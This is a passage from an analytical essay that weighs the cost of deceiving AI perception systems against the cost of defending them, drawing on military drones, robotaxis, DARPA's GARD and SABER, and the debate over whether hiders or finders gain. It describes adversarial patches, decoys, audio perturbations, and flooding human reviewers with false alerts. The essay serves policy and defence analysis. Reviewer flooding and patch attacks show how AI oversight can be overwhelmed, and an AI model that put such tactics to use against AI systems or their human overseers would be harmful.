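where $O$ is the cost of an attempt, $R_+$ is the reward for success and $R_-$ is the penalty for failure. Without a penalty, this is simply the cost of an attempt divided by the value of a success, which is also roughly where Ebel and Mitra's attacker gives up. If an attempt costs $5 and success is worth $100 to the opponent, an attack is worthwhile at any success rate above 5%. A $300 penalty for failing would raise that to 76%.

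A fine could work this way against vandals like the one in Denver, but not against a truck crew, which loses little more than the cost of the paint if its camouflage fails.

### Testing against an opponent who adapts

An owner who pays for robustness must also test whether it works. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in American weapons, requires testing to show that a system works as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. The January 2023 version also requires retesting after changes to the system, including automated checks that new software hasn't damaged its safety features. It doesn't specify which countermeasures to test or how often the weapon must withstand them.

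Any specific number would take many trials to prove. To be 95% confident that a countermeasure fools a weapon less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 trials without a failure. Testing ten countermeasures in five kinds of weather and light would take about 15,000 trials. Simulation can replace many of these, but printed patterns have often behaved differently outdoors than on a screen. The requirement is also hard to combine with rapid retraining, because a unit that updates its drones every ten days has no time for long tests. The directive doesn't bind Russia or Ukraine, and both can test new software in combat.

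Vehicle rules include less about deception. UN Regulation 155, which applies to new cars in the European Union, requires manufacturers to identify and manage cybersecurity risks, but it mostly concerns networks, software and data. ISO 21448, an industry standard, covers cases where a working system misjudges its surroundings, but leaves deliberate attacks to cybersecurity standards. Neither fits a sticker on a road sign well, because the sticker is a deliberate attack that makes a working system misjudge its surroundings without anyone tampering with a computer.

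A 2024 American standard for automatic emergency braking includes tests for false alarms, in which a car must drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without braking hard. Neither test uses an object meant to deceive the car, so a car could pass both and still brake for a projected image of a pedestrian.

#### GARD and SABER

DARPA began a programme called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) in 2019. Most defences at the time worked against only one type of attack, and DARPA wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against broad classes of attack, and realistic ways to test them. GARD's most visible results are test tools, including the Armory platform for running attacks against defences and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in real places. In 2024 DARPA said it was passing GARD's work to the Pentagon's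 office for digital technology and AI.

These tools make defences easier to check, which matters because many have failed against attackers who understood them. But GARD, despite its name, didn't produce a general guarantee of robustness, and in 2025 NIST still considered such guarantees missing.

DARPA next launched SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a narrower program meant to build a team that attacks American AI-enabled ground vehicles and aircraft as an enemy would, combining physical deception with electronic warfare and hacking. It concentrates on systems due to enter service within one to three years. DARPA doesn't appear to have published any success rates from these exercises, and it has good reason not to, since a list of what works against American drones would save an opponent most of the development cost.

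## The argument that fooling machines will stay cheaper

Tests can show that a perception system withstands the countermeasures somebody has thought of, but not that it would withstand the next one. That is one reason to suspect that fooling machines will always cost less than making them hard to fool. The full argument has five premises, which different writers tend to defend separately:

1. The opponent needs one trick that works, while the owner has to stop them all.
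2. A trick that fools one copy of a model fools every copy.
3. Imitating an object costs less than building a sensor that can expose the imitation.
4. Trained models make mistakes that nobody knows how to cure cheaply.
5. The owner can't make up for this by being suspicious, because false alarms are expensive too.

All five are at least partly true, and all five face a serious objection.

### One trick against all of them

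Youqian Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, finds this asymmetry in the standards that researchers apply to one another. An attack paper only has to show that some attack works, so it can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions. A defence paper claims that no attack will work, so it has to show that its method holds up on many models, against attackers who adapt to it, without making the model much less useful.

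Zhang argues that this discourages defence research. Sixteen surveys of AI security cited 644 different attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24, and 15 other surveys had an average ratio of 2.15. Among the cited papers from three leading computer-vision conferences, attacks outnumbered defences by between 4.6 and 17 to one. But the overall ratio depends a good deal on which surveys are included. One of the 16, on attacks by people who can't see inside the model, cited 172 attack papers and five defence papers. If a paper is counted once for each survey that cites it, leaving that survey out lowers the ratio from 1.40 to 1.10.

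A shortage of papers on defences wouldn't show that they cost more than attacks. Zhang points out that companies have little reason to publish the defences they use, and that favourable test conditions make many attacks look more dangerous than they are.

The main objection is that an opponent who needs only one trick still has to find it, often without being able to test it on the real system. Luo (2026) describes a similar handicap in *Whetstones*, a study of malware that adapts to the programs used to detect it. Luo's detector learned offline from 884,000 stored records of normal activity, whereas the malware could learn only by acting on a live computer and either surviving or not. Luo estimates that the detector's advantage in learning is 10,000 to 100,000 times and argues that better algorithms won't shrink it. The defender can also mislead the malware by letting it succeed on a decoy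 computer. A drone unit could similarly spare a few striped trucks so that Russian crews keep painting stripes that no longer work, but each spared truck would deliver its load.

But an opponent can often practise on a stand-in model, which worked almost as well as having the real one in RAND's digital test. The Marines under the cardboard box thought through a defence without probing it, and Luo also accepts that human intruders can do this and so don't share the malware's handicap.

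Tricks are much easier to test on robotaxis than on AI-guided weapons. Robotaxis drive in public all day, and a vandal who puts down a cone can see within seconds whether it worked, while a truck crew trying to fool a weapon may never find out. Needing only one trick that works should therefore help opponents most against civilian vehicles.

### Copies of the mistake and copies of the repair

Human drivers differ, so a confusing sign misleads only some of them. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake, so an opponent who finds a trick that works on one car can use it on the whole fleet.

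The owner can copy the repair just as widely. RAND's Zhang and colleagues write that once someone has detected an attack, updating the model against that specific example is often trivial. They expect a patch to take days or weeks to develop and hours to install, but how soon anyone notices the attack depends largely on luck and on how often people check the system's output. Luo lists this kind of copying among six economic principles of fighting malware, five of which favour the defender. One new rule can protect millions of computers, while the attacker has to adapt to each environment separately.

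However, fixing a system against one adversarial example doesn't stop an opponent from computing another, and a trick that nobody notices stays fully effective across the fleet.

An owner could instead try to keep its machines from all making the same mistakes. RAND's researchers tested one way of doing this by dividing the training pictures among three models, so that the owner could replace a compromised model with another. When attacked by someone without access to the model, each of the three classified only 10–12% of pictures correctly, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the pictures. The three models were weaker because each had learned from a third of the data.

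Training several different designs on all the data would avoid that loss but cost more. It may also help less than hoped, since patterns that fool one model often fool others. Such transfer is far from certain, though. The patterns that fooled the stop-sign reader in one production car did not fool the reader in the other car that had one.

### Matching every sensor

A foam drone with a reflector costs far less than the radar it fools, but the same radar is used on every drone that comes near, including the real ones. The fair comparison is therefore between the total the opponent spends on decoys and the total the radar's owner spends on telling them apart from real drones.

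Suppose the opponent has $n$ decoys and the owner has $m$ machines. If the owner adds a sensor at a price of $s$ per machine, and the opponent can match the new measurement for $c$ per decoy, the owner spends less when

$$ms < nc$$

At hypothetical prices of $50 to heat a mannequin and $300 for a thermal camera, heating 1,000 mannequins would cost $50,000. Putting cameras on 10,000 attack drones would cost $3 million, but putting them on 100 scout drones would cost $30,000. If the scouts choose the targets, the drones' owner gets most of the benefit for a hundredth of the price. Imitation can therefore be cheaper or more expensive than detection for the same decoy and sensor, depending on how the owner organises the search.

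An opponent has to fool every kind of sensor the machine uses. RAND's Zhang and colleagues note that a printed pattern wouldn't fool radar or a receiver that picks up the target's radio signals. Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that Chinese troops are learning to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, so that an enemy's AI misidentifies them.

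Luo argues that each new disguise also gives the defender something new to look for, so each one helps the attacker less. Zebra stripes on a truck are an example. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) describe a way around this in *Military Deception*. Software that detects fakes has to know what the real thing looks like, so an army can keep genuine examples scarce, or insert oddities into its real radio traffic to make the real signals look suspicious too. This is cheaper than perfecting the fakes, and it resembles hiding a warhead in a balloon.

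Extra sensors also help only if the software uses them well. In March 2018 an Uber test car with cameras, LiDAR and radar killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, although nobody was trying to fool the car. According to RAND's analysis of the official investigation, two of the three sensor systems failed to detect the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote among them would have failed too. In the last 5.6 seconds the software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of the pedestrian's earlier movement, so it never predicted that the pedestrian was about to cross the car's path.

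Uber later changed the software to keep that record, and the investigators reported that the new version would have avoided the collision. The fix used sensors the car already had. Some of the apparent cost of sensing is therefore the cost of earlier software mistakes, which an owner pays only once.

### What people ignore and models don't

People show that a perception system can resist many of the patterns that fool trained models. In two tests, software relied on details of a recording that people ignore. RAND's researchers altered a recording of the words "we plan on retreating" so that software transcribed it as "continue forward", although they could hear no difference. In the other test, software became much worse at recognising the speaker when the recording's sampling rate was reduced by a tenth, a change that people again could not hear.

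Human vision runs on very little power and copes with graffiti, glare and a sticker on a stop sign, so the lack of a cheap fix in 2026 doesn't mean that none is possible. Nobody knows which parts of human vision could carry over to a machine. People combine what they see with memory, movement and a great deal of knowledge about why a sign might be where it is, and this knowledge, rather than better eyesight, may be why the sticker doesn't fool them.

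The comparison also somewhat favors humans, because an opponent can search a copy of a model for a pattern that fools it but can't do the same with a human brain. People may be harder to fool partly because opponents lack this access. Even the designers of dazzle paint, who had only trial and error, managed to mislead observers slightly about a ship's heading. Geist and Blumenthal describe a computer-generated picture that resembles a room at first glance but contains no object that a person or a model can identify. They suggest that an army could use decoys and false signals to make a battlefield just as meaningless to both.

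Making a decoy that fools people requires no calculation. Soldiers have mistaken dummies for real targets in many wars, and the dummy launchers in Ukraine are meant to fool human drone operators. RAND's Zhang and colleagues argue that an opponent with a transmitter that can put false objects into a radar image could fool analysts as well as software, so it would have no reason to choose a trick that works only on AI.

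If engineers made models as robust as human vision, an opponent would lose its cheapest tool, prints, and would have to buy decoys, nets or transmitters instead. Deceiving small drones and cars would probably become a good deal more expensive. Better models would make no difference to an air force that already sends foam drones past radar crews.

### Suspicion and its price

If an owner sets a system to treat every input as a possible trick, a car will stop for shadows and a drone will never attack. Changing the system around the model may be cheaper than changing the model itself. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) treats the design of the wider system and its procedures as an effective defence. A car with a map of stop signs doesn't have to rely on its camera for each one. After striking a launcher, a drone unit can listen for whether the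 shelling continues.

Waiting is another inexpensive check. It may be enough to expose a mannequin, but a crew with a missile coming towards it has no time to wait.

The most common safeguard is a person who reviews each alert. Reviewers can reject most of the patterns that fool only software, but an opponent can use up their limited time. RAND's researchers warned that decoys could occupy an army's reviewers until the army had to ignore its AI system.

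Suppose a reviewer can check 60 alerts an hour and receives 30, of which ten are real. The reviewer has time to check them all. If an opponent's decoys add another 100 alerts an hour, the reviewer can check only 46% of the total and, choosing at random, will on average miss more than half of the real targets, even if they recognise every decoy they check.

Several writers expect armies to use this method deliberately. Defense One (2025) describes Chinese companies that sell equipment that generates false targets, and explains that filling the airwaves with false signals makes an enemy's AI waste time and limited computing power. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI Induced Fog of War* (2026) warns that the people who oversee military AI could suffer sensory overload and might then be unable to exercise proper judgement. The Atlantic Council calls humans the most vulnerable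 element of military AI, although its reasons include phishing and lost skills as well as noisy data.

A human check is therefore useful against a few clever patterns but much less useful against large numbers of crude decoys, though the opponent does have to pay for those decoys. The owner can rank the alerts so that the reviewer first sees those most likely to be real, but the ranking depends on the same model that the opponent is trying to fool.

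### Per attempt, per success or over a campaign

Even if all five premises always held, they wouldn't show who pays more, because none of them accounts for how often an opponent uses a trick, how long the trick works or what a success is worth.

In an invented example, truck crews spend $20,000 designing a pattern and $50 on each print, and put it on 400 trucks. It works on one truck in five, so it saves 80 trucks from attack. The drones' owner then spends $30,000 on retraining, which makes the pattern useless. Without the retraining, the crews would have put the pattern on another 400 trucks and saved 80 more. Each truck saved before the retraining also costs the owner a $600 drone.

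| What the comparison counts | Opponent's cost | Owner's cost | Owner's cost divided by opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One print against one retraining | $50 | $30,000 | 600 |
| One success, achieved or prevented | $500 | $375 | 0.75 |
| The whole round, including lost drones | $40,000 | $78,000 | 1.95 |

The owner loses badly on the first line, wins on the second and loses again on the third. The first line, the usual comparison of two prices, is the least informative. The third is the best guide to a long contest, but it leaves out the value of the trucks that got through, which is far more than either side spent.

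If the owner had retrained after the first 100 trucks, the owner's bill for the round would have fallen to $42,000. The crews would still have spent less, at $25,000, but they would have saved only 20 trucks, at $1,250 for each, and would have had to pay for a new design four times as often.

The premises do support the weaker conclusion that some trick will probably be cheap to try as long as models have flaws that nobody can list in advance. Whether that trick is cheap to use for a year against an attentive owner depends on the actual figures.

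### A perceiver without flaws

Some of this cost has nothing to do with flaws in the model. Imagine a perceiver that never misinterprets a measurement. Its opponent builds a replica that gives exactly the same readings as the real object on every sensor. If a share $\pi$ of the objects in view are real, and both kinds produce a reading $x$ with the same probability $f(x)$, then

$$P(\text{real}\mid x)=\frac{\pi f(x)}{\pi f(x)+(1-\pi)f(x)}=\pi$$

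If a replica produces the same sensor readings as the real object, those readings can't help a perception system tell the two apart. The system has only its prior estimate of how common replicas are, and no amount of training or computing power changes that. Even flawless software therefore can't force an opponent to spend more than the price of a replica to fool it.

Luo acknowledges the same limit for malware, since a program that perfectly matched normal activity would escape the detector. On a public test dataset, the detector caught only 22–42% of the activity in the operation where human attackers behaved most like ordinary users. Luo argues that malware has to do something to be useful, and that doing it leaves traces. This reasoning also applies to a truck, which has to drive to deliver its load, but not to a dummy launcher, which only has to stand in a field.

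The minimum cost of fooling a machine depends on the object and the sensors. The prankster in Denver needed only the price of a cone, while a pilot facing the newest missiles needs close to the price of a small aircraft. Each new kind of sensor can raise the minimum until a replica costs as much as the real object. Past that point, an opponent might as well buy a second launcher instead of a replica.

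Hiding also has a minimum cost. An army can protect lorries carrying shells by sending out empty ones as well. The two look the same from above unless the sensor can detect how much lower a loaded lorry sits on its wheels. But the army still has to supply fuel and drivers for the empty lorries, and put both at some risk.

A flawless perceiver can still win if acting on a mistake is cheap enough. Suppose a launcher worth $V$ stands among $n$ perfect replicas that cost $c$ each, and that the owner has to fire at every object, at $r$ a shot, to be sure of hitting the launcher. This is worth doing as long as

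$$r(n+1)<V$$

If the launcher is worth $3 million and a shot costs $100,000, 29 replicas are enough to make the attack pointless. At $10,000 each, they cost $290,000, about a tenth of the launcher's value. If a shot costs $1,000, the defender needs 2,999 replicas, which cost about ten times as much as the launcher. In general, replicas are worth buying only if each costs less than a shot.

That is the same comparison as between a Gerbera and a Sting, and it doesn't depend on how well the owner can tell real from fake. An owner that can't improve its machines' perception can instead try to lower the cost of each mistake. A drone unit can do this by using cheaper drones. A robotaxi company can do it only for needless stops, because it can't make hitting a pedestrian cheap.

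### Hiders and finders

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, has argued since 2019 that AI may help those who hide more than those who search for them. A hider knows exactly what forces it has and where they are, so it can build a complete model of them and use it to plan a deception. The finder has to build its picture from noisy and incomplete data, some of which the hider may have planted. Geist's argument doesn't depend on flaws in trained models, so it would still apply if training improved.

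Geist and Blumenthal also explain why deception hasn't dominated war. Armies have usually planned it haphazardly, it takes resources away from fighting, and a deception the enemy sees through is worse than none. They think AI could change this through what they call "fog of war machines", software that would automatically plan deceptions to mislead an enemy about the battlefield.

In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Lin (2025) gives two reasons why extra sensors may not solve the finder's problem. First, the finder needs a theory of which data to distrust, but can't get one from the data alone, because any data supporting it might also be false. Second, combining the data takes a great deal of computation.

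The second reason is that matching detections across sensors gets much harder as sensors are added. If two sensors each detect ten vehicles, there are 3.6 million ways to match the detections. A third sensor raises that to about 13 trillion. Computers can quickly find the best match for two sensors without trying every possibility, but with three or more the general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A hider can try to create the difficult cases by crowding similar decoys together.

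Lin points out that this argument concerns the worst case, which a commander may never face. Lin also notes that an approximate answer often takes much less computation and may be good enough if the designers' assumptions about the battlefield are right. Geist's case is therefore most convincing for an enormous task such as finding every mobile missile in a large country, where missing one could be disastrous. It is much less convincing for a drone following one truck or a car tracking one pedestrian.

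Geist also co-wrote a RAND report on how AI could change warfare (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026). According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, the report argues that uncertainty on the battlefield may increase, because cheap decoys and electronic tricks can confuse a much richer opponent searching for targets. The report is more hopeful about defending against hacking, since AI could help programmers remove flaws before anyone uses the software. The two conclusions are compatible because defenders can fix their own software but have no such control over an enemy's decoys.

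Other writers expect AI to make hiding harder. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre predicts a more transparent battlefield on which camouflage, deception and decoys become more valuable. *AI and ISR*, an online essay, contrasts the view of the political scientists Lieber and Press that finders are gaining with critics' reply that hiders have usually adapted faster than expected. Scharre and Geist disagree about whether finders or hiders will gain the advantage, but both give reason to expect more decoys, so a rise in the number of decoys would be poor evidence for either position.

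Geist and Blumenthal expect improved deception to help attackers in some circumstances and defenders in others. They fear that countries will no longer be able to judge who has the advantage, and will spend more on vigilance as a result. On nuclear weapons, Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* presents Geist's argument as fairly reassuring, because a country that can still hide its missiles has less reason to fear a disarming first strike.

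Some analysts think it is too early to say whom autonomy favours. Kallenborn, in *Swords and Shields*, argues that the answer depends on which uses turn out to matter, how reliable the machines are and what they cost. Machines can fail even when no opponent interferes. Russia's Uran-9, an uncrewed combat vehicle, had trouble in Syria spotting enemies more than 1.25 miles away, and its sensors and weapons were useless while it was moving.

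*From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone*, an article from Georgetown University, warns against assuming that cheaper technology favours the poorer side. Its best example is the torpedo boat, a small, fast and fairly cheap vessel that some French strategists in the late 19th century expected to make Britain's large warships too vulnerable to use. Navies answered with nets, quick-firing guns and the destroyer, a new kind of ship that was also small and fast. But the article also notes that ballistic missiles and nuclear-armed submarines outpaced the countermeasures against them, so the torpedo boat doesn't prove that defenders always find an answer.

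Destroyers protected battleships without making them any better at surviving a torpedo. Ukraine's interceptor drones similarly made it cheaper to shoot at decoys without making the decoys easier to recognise. Someone who considered only how well machines perceive would have overlooked both solutions.
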